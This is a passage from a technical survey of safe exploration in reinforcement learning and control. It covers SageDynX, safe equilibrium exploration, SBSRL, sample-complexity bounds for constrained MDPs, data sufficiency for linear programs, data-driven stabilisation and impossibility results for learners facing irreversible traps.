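where x is the state, u is the control input, f* is the unknown function and η is noise of at most a known size η̄. The limits on x and u are fixed in advance. A separate Gaussian process models each component of the state, with a known bound on its RKHS norm. After n updates, the set Fₙ contains every function that has stayed within all the uncertainty ranges so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it always contains f*.

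As in the theorem for unknown limits, the system needs a safe set that never shrinks and that it can move around in. Here, a known backup policy must also keep the system inside the set, with a margin, under every model in Fₙ. One way to build such a set is to sample models from Fₙ and find a Lyapunov function that works for all of them.

A policy here is an H-step plan that chooses each input based on the current state. It belongs to the pessimistic set if it respects the limits and ends in the safe set under every model in Fₙ, whatever the noise. It belongs to the optimistic set if it does so under at least one model in Fₙ while keeping a distance of ε from every limit.

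#### Why every exploratory plan is informative

To explore, the system looks for a pessimistic policy that would, under at least one model in Fₙ, pass through a point where the uncertainty range is at least ε_d wide. The system may never reach that point, because that model may be wrong, but it still learns something. For example, if a rover plans to measure a distant slope on the assumption that its wheels will grip, it either measures the slope or slips and learns about the sand.

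The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every range along the real trajectory was narrower than a smaller threshold, ε_c. Then the model was accurate along the way, and the predicted trajectory can't have been far from the real one. The width of the ranges changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, so the ranges along the predicted trajectory must also have been narrower than

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + η̄),

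where S is the sum of (L + L_w)ʲ over the steps of the plan, starting from j = 0. But the system picked this plan because it passes through a point with a range of at least ε_d. So at least one range on the real trajectory must have been ε_c or wider, and every plan yields at least one informative measurement.

#### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the following hold:

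- The system respects its limits at every time step.
- Exploration ends after at most n* plans. If a plan lasts H_c steps, n* is the largest n for which n/(βₙγₙ) ≤ C/ε_c², with C = 8H_c / ln(1 + H_c/σ²).
- By then, the system has certified every policy that is safe with a margin of ε and connects to the policies it had already certified. It may first have to move to another state in the safe set.

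As in SafeOpt, the number of plans is finite because each one uses up part of a limited information budget. Prajapat and colleagues call the result maximum safe dynamics learning, and it doesn't require an accurate model everywhere. For example, the controller of a racing car that must stay on the track doesn't need a model of how the car handles on grass.

The guarantee requires much more exploration for long plans, because the proof allows errors to grow at every step. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, no noise and a policy whose inputs change no faster than the state, the proof requires ε to be about 165 times ε_c for a 10-step plan and about 1,540 times ε_c for a 20-step plan. Since the bound on n contains 1/ε_c², the 20-step plan requires roughly 90 times as much exploration for the same ε, even before other terms change. Noise also sets a minimum for ε, proportional to η̄, that no amount of data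 can reduce.

### Stopping when more exploration cannot pay

Learning everything that is safe to learn wastes time if the system has a particular task. SageDynX, the practical algorithm in the same paper, compares two returns (total rewards over H steps). The optimistic return is the highest possible under any model in Fₙ and any optimistic policy. The pessimistic return is the highest that a certified policy can guarantee. SageDynX calculates it under the mean model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty along the trajectory.

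Exploration stops once

pessimistic return ≥ optimistic return − Kε,

where K is a constant that depends on the problem. If no remaining model allows more than 100 points and a certified policy guarantees 97, further exploration can gain at most 3. The system can stop at this point even if large parts of its model are still poor.

Until then, SageDynX searches for a certified plan that passes through an uncertain point, preferably near the optimistic trajectory. As soon as it collects an informative measurement, it updates the model and replans from its current state, as SageMPC does.

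The theorem for SageDynX guarantees safety, termination within n* iterations and a near-optimal return. It needs the additional assumption that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c. The performance guarantee covers only H steps, but the safety guarantee has no time limit.

### How close the method is to the minimum

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm with this performance guarantee needs. They consider a special case in which the next state is an unknown function of the input alone, plus noise, and the reward equals the state. Learning to act well then means finding the function's maximum from noisy readings, a problem for which Scarlett and colleagues proved lower bounds in 2017.

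For the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, the two bounds grow at these rates as ε shrinks:

| | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Any algorithm needs at least | (σ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(n/2) |
| SageDynX needs at most | (1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^(2n) |

Here n is the number of state components and B bounds the RKHS norm. Both rates contain 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the number of samples, whatever the algorithm. Prajapat and colleagues conclude that SageDynX is close to optimal for such kernels. That is true of the dependence on ε, but the logarithmic factors in the two bounds differ greatly. With n = 4, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper bound. The gap is larger for the rougher functions of the Matérn kernel.

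The special case also has only one uncertain step, so errors can't build up. The lower bound therefore doesn't show whether the steep growth in requirements for longer plans is unavoidable.

### Simulated drones and racing cars

In simulations, Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with a controller that learned nothing and with a two-stage method that explored before pursuing the task. In one simulation, a drone with six state components had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects. In another, a car with four state components had to follow a reference path without leaving the track. The researchers ran each task with 10 random seeds and measured regret by how far the vehicle was from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have put it.

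SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much regret as the alternatives in both tasks. Part of this gap comes from the design of the comparison, because the two-stage method explored at random for the first 500 steps of the drone task and the first 1,000 of the car task. The more practical result is that SageDynX computed a sequence of controls for the car in about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card.

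The simulations don't fully meet the conditions of the theorem. No computer can check a plan against infinitely many models, so the researchers checked it against a finite sample. The theory then requires stricter limits to account for the models left out. The researchers left the limits unchanged and adjusted the number of samples until the results were reliable.

### Safe equilibrium exploration

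Prajapat and colleagues define the end of exploration in terms of the policies the system has certified. Yang and colleagues define it as an equilibrium between the model and the region where the system may act. A better model allows a larger region, which provides data to improve the model further. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between expanding the region and improving the model until it can do neither.

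SEE assumes deterministic dynamics and uses no probabilities. Its model lists the possible next states for each state and action, and the list must always include the true next state. Unlikely next states are treated the same as likely ones because the aim is to rule out violations altogether.

A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is within the safety limit and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. The zone includes actions because only some actions may be safe in a given state. In one of the paper's test tasks, an object moves along a line between −20 and 20 and can change its velocity by at most 2 per step. At position 16 with velocity −11, it has to brake as hard as possible at every step, and it turns round exactly at −20. If it brakes by only 1 in the first step, it will go past −20.

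#### Finding the largest zone

SEE gives each state-action pair the value G = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the system breaks a limit, assuming the best actions and the worst possible next states. If γ = 0.9, a violation 10 steps away gives G = 0.35. If the system can avoid violations forever, G is zero. The values satisfy

G(x,u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · max min G(x′,u′),

where c(x) is 1 if the state already breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over the possible next states x′, and the minimum is over the next actions u′. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly brings any initial guess closer to the one correct solution. The pairs with G = 0 form the largest feasible zone under the current model.

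#### Finding the least uncertain model

SEE then removes as many possible next states as it can. Inside the zone, the system can safely try every action, so SEE replaces each list with the one next state it observes. Outside the zone, SEE relies on a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics. If an action leads to position 5 and L = 2, then a state-action pair one unit away must lead somewhere between 3 and 7. SEE removes any next state that can't be part of a complete model satisfying the Lipschitz bound. The resulting model is the least uncertain one for that zone.

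Yang and colleagues prove that the lists never grow and the zone never shrinks from one round to the next. If neither changes in a round, the system has reached the equilibrium. With finitely many states and actions, this happens after a finite number of rounds. The final zone may be smaller than the one a system with perfect knowledge would have, because some uncertainty outside it can remain forever.

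The theorem doesn't cover how much data this takes. It assumes that in each round the system observes the result of every pair in the zone, and that the system can start in any state it chooses.

#### Why expansion needs a continuity assumption

Yang and colleagues set out to prove that safe exploration needs some form of the usual assumption that similar choices have similar effects. Suppose a zone is already as large as the old model allows, and a new model allows the system to add more state-action pairs. Under the old model, at least one of those pairs could have led to a state outside the enlarged zone. The new model must rule out that next state, so it must be more certain about a pair outside the old zone. Since all the new data come from inside the old zone, this certainty must be inferred from other pairs, which requires some assumption about how pairs are related.

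Something therefore has to connect what happens inside the zone to what happens outside it. The paper argues, without a formal proof, that this has to be some form of continuity, but the argument doesn't show that it must be Lipschitz continuity. If engineers know a rover's equation of motion except for one friction coefficient, they can use a measurement in one place to learn about every other place with the same coefficient.

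#### The link to the clique problem

The least uncertain model is hard to compute exactly. Yang and colleagues draw a graph with one node for each combination of state, action and possible next state. Two nodes are connected if they belong to different state-action pairs and are compatible with the Lipschitz constant. A complete model picks one node for every state-action pair, and these nodes must form a clique, meaning that they are all connected to each other. SEE can remove a possible next state if and only if its node belongs to no clique of this size.

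Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The paper treats its own problem as equally hard, but it doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary clique problem into one of its graphs. Moldovan and Abbeel's 3SAT proof includes such a step. The graphs in SEE have a special structure that could make the problem easier.

In practice, SEE uses a simpler test, which removes a next state if some other pair has no next state compatible with it. If L is large enough, this never removes the true next state, but it can miss combinations that fail only when three or more pairs are considered together, so the zone may be smaller than it could be. Even this test takes on the order of N³M³ operations in the worst case, for N pairs with up to M next states each. In the moving-object task, N is 6,355 and M is 13 at the start, which gives over 500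 trillion operations.

#### Results and sensitivity

SEE stayed within the limits in three simulated tasks. It found 100% of the true maximum zone for the moving object, 52% for a pendulum and 96% for a unicycle steering round an obstacle. The pendulum figure could be low because the equilibrium itself is small or because the simpler test left too many next states on the lists, and the experiment can't show which.

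The results depended heavily on L. In the moving-object task, the true value is 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 16% stopped exploration almost immediately, whereas a high L only slowed exploration in the one-dimensional rover example for SafeOpt. The difference is probably partly due to the grid. Neighbouring points are always a full step apart, so the system can't make up for a high L by measuring closer to the edge of the zone.

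Prior knowledge had a similar effect. SEE started with the exact dynamics in an area around the point of rest. Reducing the radius of that area from 2 to 1 cut the final zone from 100% to 0.44%. The unicycle needed no such area, because it could start at the far edge of the map, heading away from the obstacle.

When L is unknown, Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration produces a reasonable result, without going below the true value. This is risky on a physical machine because the zone can expand either because L is now realistic or because it is too low, and the two cases look the same until something breaks. They also describe a statistical way to estimate L from existing data, but the estimate can be too low if the data miss the places where the dynamics change fastest.

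### Sampling models instead of checking them all

The SageDynX simulations checked plans against a finite sample of models without the correction that the theory requires. Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), the method of Vignola and colleagues, accounts for sampling in its guarantee. It draws M random functions from a Gaussian process before learning begins. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of these functions is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe under every sample, with enough margin to cover an error of ζ, is then safe under the true dynamics. As data come in, SBSRL clips the samples to the current uncertainty ranges, which never moves the sample that is within ζ farther from the true dynamics.

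The required sample is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where d is the number of state components. The function φ measures how rarely a random function stays close to zero: the probability that it stays within ζ everywhere is exp(−φ(ζ)). With d = 4, δ = 0.05 and φ = 1, M is about 1,200 for B = 1 and about 490,000 for B = 2.

These figures are optimistic, because ζ usually has to be tiny. The safety margin is ζ√d·T²·C/σ, where T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the maximum cost per step and σ is the noise level. For 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, the margin is 200,000 times ζ. If the initial policy stays 10 units below the cost limit, ζ has to be below 0.00005. A random function almost never stays that close to zero, so φ and M become very large. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice,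 but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller samples.

SBSRL maximises the ordinary reward subject to a minimum amount of uncertainty along the trajectory, whereas some other methods add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states. The requirement has no effect if the best policy for the task already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it, learning stops, and the theorem guarantees that the final policy is near-optimal among those the system could reach safely. In the pendulum task, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than two versions of an earlier method, ActSafe, that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

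The three guarantees are not interchangeable:

| | SageDynX | SEE | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safety means | Every state respects the limits | Every state respects the limits | Expected total cost per episode stays below a limit |
| Noise | Bounded | None | Gaussian |
| Resets | None | Can start in any state | After every episode |
| Chance that safety holds | At least 1 − δ | Certain, if the assumptions hold | At least 1 − 2δ |

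SBSRL has the weakest definition of safety because it limits costs only in expectation. However, by assuming Gaussian noise, it avoids an exponential dependence on plan length. Vignola and colleagues note that this dependence would return if they relied on Lipschitz constants instead, as SageDynX does.

SBSRL was also tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. It started from a policy trained on recorded drives, improved on it and kept the collision penalty within the limit in three runs. A version that used only the average prediction had a higher penalty. The test used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorems don't apply to it.

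### Why disconnected safe regions stay out of reach

None of these methods is guaranteed to find every safe policy. For example, a toy car that enters a frictionless vertical loop with a radius of one metre at less than about 4.4 metres per second rolls partway up and comes back down. Between about 4.4 and 7 metres per second it falls off, and above that it completes the loop. A learner that starts slowly can certify speeds up to about 4.4 metres per second, but it may never find the safe speeds above 7 because the speeds in between are unsafe.

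Prajapat and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose exploration has ended, but some optimistic policy that connects to the certified ones is not yet certified. Then there must be one just outside the certified set, almost identical to a certified policy. The model is accurate along the certified policy, so it is also accurate along its neighbour, and all remaining models predict nearly the same trajectory for the neighbour. If the neighbour stays far enough from the limits under one model, it must be safe under all of them, and the system would already have certified it. The argument extends the certified set along any continuous path of safe policies, but it doesn't reach policies separated from that set by a gap, such as a speed of 7 metres per second, which has no certified neighbour.

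This limits what the theorem guarantees, but the other region could still be certified. The expansion theorem of Yang and colleagues allows a zone to gain a separate piece if the model is accurate enough there. A learner that knew the laws of mechanics could work out the speed needed for a full loop from slow runs, but one that knew only a Lipschitz constant would usually be too uncertain at 7 metres per second. Yang and colleagues expect exploration to stay within the region where it began, and say that reaching another region would require starting again inside that region.

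The margin ε can also create gaps. If two rooms are joined by a corridor 50 centimetres wider than the robot, a margin of 20 centimetres on each side leaves the rooms connected, but a margin of 30 centimetres separates them. Vignola and colleagues point out that a smaller margin can merge separate regions. For SageDynX, however, noise sets a minimum for ε, so even with more data the guarantee may not cover the second room.

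## How much data a guarantee needs, and which data

The theorems for unknown limits and unknown dynamics leave a wide gap between the most data their algorithms may use and the least that any algorithm would need. Researchers have nearly closed this gap for systems with a finite number of states and actions. They can calculate how much more data a system needs if its final policy must respect a limit exactly instead of approximately.

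### Limits on expected total cost

These results use constrained MDPs that limit the total cost over time, not the safety of each state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, divide learning into episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Each step brings a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1. The learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition rule. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

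maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

Suppose a rover can spend each day in a valley, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, or on a plain, for a reward of 1 and no cost. If the expected daily cost can be at most b = 1, the best policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin every morning. The expected reward is then 3 and the expected cost is 1, but the rover exceeds the limit on about half the days. A limit on expected cost therefore suits battery use or wear better than crashes.

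The safety margin ζ is b minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Here ζ = 1, because a rover that stays on the plain has an expected cost of 0.

With finite data, a learner can only get close to the best policy, whose expected reward is V*. There are two standards for the policy it returns, and the learner must meet them with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Relaxed feasibility requires V_r(π) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π) ≤ b + ε, so the policy may break the limit slightly.
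- Strict feasibility requires V_r(π) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π) ≤ b, so only the reward may fall short.

### How much more data strict feasibility needs

Liu and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The relaxed figure matches the known minimum for an unconstrained MDP. A limit that the policy may break slightly therefore adds almost nothing to the data requirement, while a strict limit multiplies it by H²/ζ².

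For S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Standard | Ratio to relaxed | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1 | 320,000 |
| Strict, ζ = 1 | 100 | 32 million |
| Strict, ζ = 0.1 | 10,000 | 3.2 billion |

The ratio falls to 1 only when ζ = H, and then no policy could break the limit anyway.

The extra factor arises because the learner's cost estimates are imprecise, so it aims for a stricter limit, b − Δ, and gives up some reward. One way to meet this limit is to replace the best policy with the safest one in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. The expected cost is then at most b − Δ, and the reward falls by at most HΔ/ζ, because no episode can earn more than H. With Δ = 0.1, the rover in the example would skip the coin toss on one day in ten and stay on the plain, which lowers its expected reward from 3 to 2.8. If a day on the plain had a cost of 0.9 instead of zero, ζ would be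 0.1, and the same Δ would keep the rover out of the valley altogether.

To lose no more than ε/2 of the reward this way, Liu and colleagues set Δ = ζε/(2H). The learner then has to estimate the costs to within about Δ instead of ε, which is 2H/ζ times more precise. Statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes has to grow by a factor of (2H/ζ)², which is the factor H²/ζ² apart from the constant.

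The H² comes partly from the choice of units. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) measures rewards, costs and the margin ζ as averages per step, and in its bounds, requiring strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ², with no H² factor. A margin of 1 over 10 steps is 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is again 100.

#### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid the factor

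Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved a matching lower bound. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. It discounts future rewards by γ, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of SA + 1 problems that differ only in some of their transition probabilities. They show that any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility on all of them needs on the order of

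SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

samples. The problems are hard because the best policy can lie exactly at the limit. A small error in its estimated cost can then make it look infeasible, and the learner has to settle for a policy whose reward is lower by up to the error divided by (1 − γ)ζ.

A learner without a simulator can't do better than the best learner with one, since a simulator can reproduce any episode. Liu and colleagues use this argument to show that their bound is close to the minimum, so in the worst case their algorithm needs almost no extra data to learn from real episodes instead of a simulator. A particular problem may need far less data than the hardest one.

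Liu and colleagues treat a single limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves bounds for d limits when a simulator is available. These bounds grow by a factor of d for relaxed feasibility and d³ for strict feasibility. Three strict limits would therefore need up to 27 times as much data as one, although a better algorithm might avoid some of this increase.

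The algorithm of Liu and colleagues also takes ζ as an input, which engineers rarely know. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 from about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples. This becomes expensive when ζ is small, and if ζ is zero no amount of data is enough. (The section on proofs of infeasibility covers tests of whether ζ is positive.)

### Violations while the system is still learning

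Like most guarantees for constrained MDPs, these bounds cover only the returned policy. Without a simulator, the learner has to run other policies first, and some of them may break the limit.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm underestimates, by design, the cost of actions it has rarely tried, because otherwise it might never try them. The total excess cost after K episodes can grow like √(SAH³K). However, the algorithm also aims Δ below the limit in every episode, which gives a total margin of KΔ. This margin covers the excess after about SAH³/Δ² episodes, and substituting Δ = ζε/(2H) gives the strict bound again. The guarantee therefore relies on episodes below the limit to offset those above it.

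This affects the returned policy too, because it is a random mixture of the policies from all K episodes, including the early ones. The mixture meets the limit on average, but some policies in it may not. In the setting of Wei and colleagues, the system draws one policy from the mixture at the start and follows it forever. A fleet of machines could then meet a "strict" limit on average while some machines exceeded it permanently.

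*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't let episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. Its algorithm tightens the limit in episode t by a margin proportional to t^(−1/6), which shrinks over time. The total amount by which episodes exceed the limit then stays constant, apart from logarithmic factors, however long learning continues. But the total loss of reward over T episodes can grow like T^(5/6), compared with √T for Liu and colleagues. Ignoring constants, these rates give losses of 100,000 and 1,000 after a million episodes. Halving the average loss per episode takes 64 times as many episodes at the first rate and 4 times as many at the second.

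A limit on a whole episode can also allow a dangerous step if enough of the other steps are harmless. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) therefore sets a limit for each step, so that a safe step can't offset a dangerous one. A safe policy must exist, but the learner doesn't have to know it in advance. The learner may still break the limits while exploring, but the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

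In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) show that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs over T episodes of learning meets the limits, and the policy it returns falls short of the best by an amount proportional to 1/√T. The algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about meeting the limits. The paper extends similar guarantees for a single objective to several competing objectives, such as speed and energy use. A second version explores once and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting of the objectives without collecting more data.

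In exchange, the learner must start with a policy whose expected costs are known and below every limit. This policy serves the same purpose as the safe seed in SafeOpt. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could start with a rule-based controller that keeps to strict speed limits. If the starting policy's costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If no safe policy is known, the total violation is constant rather than zero.

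Here "zero violation" refers to expected costs, even in the version with a limit on each step, so the coin-tossing rover would qualify. This guarantee is weaker than that of SageDynX or SEE.

### Data that determine the best decision

More data don't help if they measure the wrong quantity. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test of whether a data set is enough to find the best decision. The test applies to linear programs, which include many problems in routing, scheduling and resource allocation. The task is to choose a list of non-negative numbers x that satisfies known linear equations and minimises the total cost c·x = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …. The costs c are unknown but belong to a known set C. A measurement q reveals the exact value of c·q, and the planner chooses all the measurements in advance.

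A data set is sufficient if, for every c in C, the measurements and the prior knowledge together determine which decisions are optimal.

Suppose a rover has to choose the lower-cost route from two routes with unknown costs c₁ and c₂. Measuring the difference c₁ − c₂ is enough, because its sign shows which cost is lower. Measuring only c₁ or only the sum c₁ + c₂ would leave the choice unresolved. If c₁ = 10, c₂ could be 5 or 50, and if the sum is 30, the costs could be 10 and 20 in either order. If both routes cross the same bridge, the rover can ignore the cost of crossing it, because it adds the same amount to both.

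In vector form, switching from route 2 to route 1 changes the decision by (1, −1), and measuring the difference means taking q = (1, −1). The main theorem generalises this, assuming that C is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and open (it doesn't include its boundary). The span of a data set is everything the planner can calculate by adding and scaling the measurements. The data set is sufficient if and only if its span contains every direction from one optimal decision to a neighbouring one that ties with it for some c in C.

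The proof works in both directions:

- Suppose the span misses one of these directions. Take costs at which the two neighbouring decisions tie, and change them slightly in a way that breaks the tie but leaves every measurement the same. The best decision is now different, and the data can't reveal it.
- Suppose instead that the data set is insufficient. Then two cost vectors give the same measurements but have different optimal decisions. Somewhere on the line between them, the optimum changes. The direction of that change lies outside the span.

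Prior knowledge reduces the number of directions that matter. With three routes and no prior knowledge, the rover needs data on two cost differences, such as c₁ − c₂ and c₁ − c₃. If the third route is known to cost more than 50 and the others less than 20, the third can never be the best, and c₁ − c₂ is enough. If the first route is also known to cost less than the second, the rover needs no data.

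#### All or nothing without prior knowledge

If C contains every possible cost vector, either the data set is sufficient or every decision rule based on it can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose the rover has measured only c₁ = 10. If its rule selects route 2, c₂ could be 1,010, making the cost 1,000 higher than on route 1. If its rule selects route 1, c₂ could be −990, making the cost 1,000 higher than on route 2.

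The second case needs a negative cost, so the dichotomy can fail when costs can't be negative. A rover that takes route 1 then has a cost at most 10 higher than that of the best route. The data are still insufficient to find the best route, but they are enough to limit the loss.

Small measurement errors don't change the decision either. In the two-route example, the rover still chooses correctly if the error in the measured difference is smaller than the true difference. Bennouna and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any sufficient data set, but it depends on the true costs, so a planner can't know in advance how precise the measurements have to be.

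The theorem also assumes that every measurement is harmless and that only the costs are unknown. In safe exploration, some measurements may be too dangerous to take. If the safe ones don't span all the relevant directions, repeating them will never settle the decision.

#### Finding the smallest sufficient data set

Let d* be the number of independent directions that matter. If the planner can measure any combination of costs, the smallest sufficient data set has d* measurements. If it can only measure costs one at a time, it must measure every cost that appears in any of those directions. In the two-route example, that takes two measurements instead of one.

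Bennouna and colleagues find the directions one by one. Their algorithm starts with a decision that is optimal for some costs in C. It then repeatedly searches for another possible optimum whose difference from the first lies outside the span of the directions found so far, and adds that difference to the list. It stops after d* additions. Each search is a mixed-integer program, which commercial solvers often handle well but which can take exponentially long.

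A follow-up, *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a city planning a subway line. Each survey takes months, so the city has to choose which segments to survey before it sees any results. If both ends of the line are in the north, segments far to the south are unlikely to matter. The paper proves that choosing the smallest data set is NP-hard when the restrictions on what the planner can measure are arbitrary. For some well-structured sets of permitted measurements, such as convex ones, it gives fast algorithms that use at most one measurement more than the minimum, once the relevant directions are known.

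Finding those directions is also hard. Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, prove that computing d* is NP-hard. Even checking whether prior knowledge alone settles the decision is coNP-hard.

Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the data set to determine the decision only for the costs that actually occur, not for every c in C. Under a technical condition on the constraints, a fast algorithm can find such a data set. It can also use n earlier problems with the same constraints but different costs to learn which measurements to take. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that the learned measurements fail on a new problem is at most about d*/n, or 0.5% for d* = 5 and n = 1,000. This bound requires the new costs to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

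### Controlling a system without identifying it

Control engineers have a similar theory for unknown dynamics. The traditional approach is to identify the system first, by collecting data until only one model fits, and then design a controller for that model. In *Data informativity* (2019), van Waarde and colleagues instead ask whether the data are enough to design a controller without identifying the system first.

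Their system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where x is the state, u is the control input, and A and B are unknown matrices. A feedback controller sets u = Kx, so x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t). The controller stabilises the system if the state converges to zero from any starting point. The data are informative for stabilisation if a single K stabilises every pair (A, B) that fits them, which is the same standard as for the pessimistic set.

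The test for this uses three matrices, whose columns are the observed states (X₋), the inputs (U₋) and the states that followed (X₊). The data are informative if and only if some matrix R makes X₋R the identity matrix and X₊R stable, meaning that repeatedly multiplying any vector by X₊R shrinks it to zero. The controller is then K = U₋R.

It is easy to see why this controller works. Every model that fits the data satisfies X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋. Multiplying both sides by R gives

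X₊R = A + BK.

The models may disagree about A and B, but they all predict the same behaviour under this controller.

Suppose a system follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), where the state x and the input u are single numbers and a and b are unknown. An engineer observes once that from x = 1, the input u = −1 leads to x = 0.5, so she learns only that a − b = 0.5. The true values could be a = 1.5 and b = 1, or a = 2.5 and b = 2, and in both cases the state would grow without bound if no input were applied. But under every model that fits the observation, the controller u = −x gives x(t+1) = (a − b)x(t) = 0.5x(t), so she can guarantee that the state halves at each step without knowing a and b separately.

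Other observations identify part of the system but not enough to design a controller. If she applies no input and sees the state go from 1 to 1.5, she knows that a = 1.5. But b could be positive, negative or zero, so no single controller is certain to work. If she starts from x = 0, applies u = 1 and reaches x = 1, she knows that b = 1 but nothing about a. Each possible a has a controller that works, K = −a, but no single controller works for all of them. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) distinguishes data showing that some controller exists from data that allow an engineer to choose one.

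The engineer can design a controller without having seen the system behave well. Suppose she observes the state grow from x = 1 to 1.5 with no input, and from x = 1 to 2.5 with u = 1. Weighting the first observation by 2 and the second by −1 gives X₊R = 2 × 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.5 and K = −1, the same controller as before. These two observations are enough to determine a and b, but the calculation doesn't use them.

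The condition is easier to meet if the engineer knows B. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) shows that she then only needs to find a matrix T that makes X₊R + BT stable, with K = U₋R + T. If she knows that b = 1, the observation without any input is enough, because T = −1 gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. But here the data also identify A, so the benefit comes from knowing B in advance, not from skipping identification.

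All these conditions assume exact measurements and linear dynamics. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 had affected the first observation, a − b could be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the controller would still be stable. With a disturbance of up to 0.6, a − b could be as high as 1.1, and the same controller might let the state grow. Stability is also a weaker requirement than safety, because when the state has several components, a stable controller can let it swing far past a limit before it settles.

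## Theorems on when safe learning is impossible

SafeOpt, SageDynX and the other methods above each start with some prior knowledge, such as a safe seed or a Lipschitz constant. Several theorems show what a learner can't do without such knowledge.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a rover can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.5 a day, or enter a cave it has never been in. Two worlds are possible, and they look identical from outside the cave. In one, the cave gives a reward of 1 a day forever. In the other, the floor collapses and the rover never receives any reward again.

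Let p be the probability that the rover ever enters the cave. Its decision can depend only on its observations and its own random choices, which follow the same probabilities in both worlds until it enters, so p is the same in both. The rover destroys itself with probability p in the bad world and misses the better reward with probability 1 − p in the good one. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Unlike the NP-hardness of finding safe policies, this limit comes from missing information, so a faster computer doesn't help.

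The rover can still guarantee its safety by never entering the cave. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues, an agent can't guarantee its safety, because it has tried neither of its two actions.

The argument only works if both worlds are compatible with what the learner knows, no safe observation can distinguish them, and the harm is permanent. It also applies to a learner that must cope with either world. Proving that a particular task is infeasible requires a different kind of proof, which the next section covers.

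### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) extends the argument to an agent that faces such choices repeatedly. The agent acts forever without resets, and each action brings an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It may depend on the whole history and may contain traps. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1.

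The paper considers two standards of performance:

- Strong asymptotic optimality means that in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to it goes to zero, with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality means that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

An agent choosing between a good and a bad slot machine could play the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever and still meet the weak standard, but not the strong one. An agent can fall into a trap and still meet either standard, because both compare its performance only with what is still possible from its current position.

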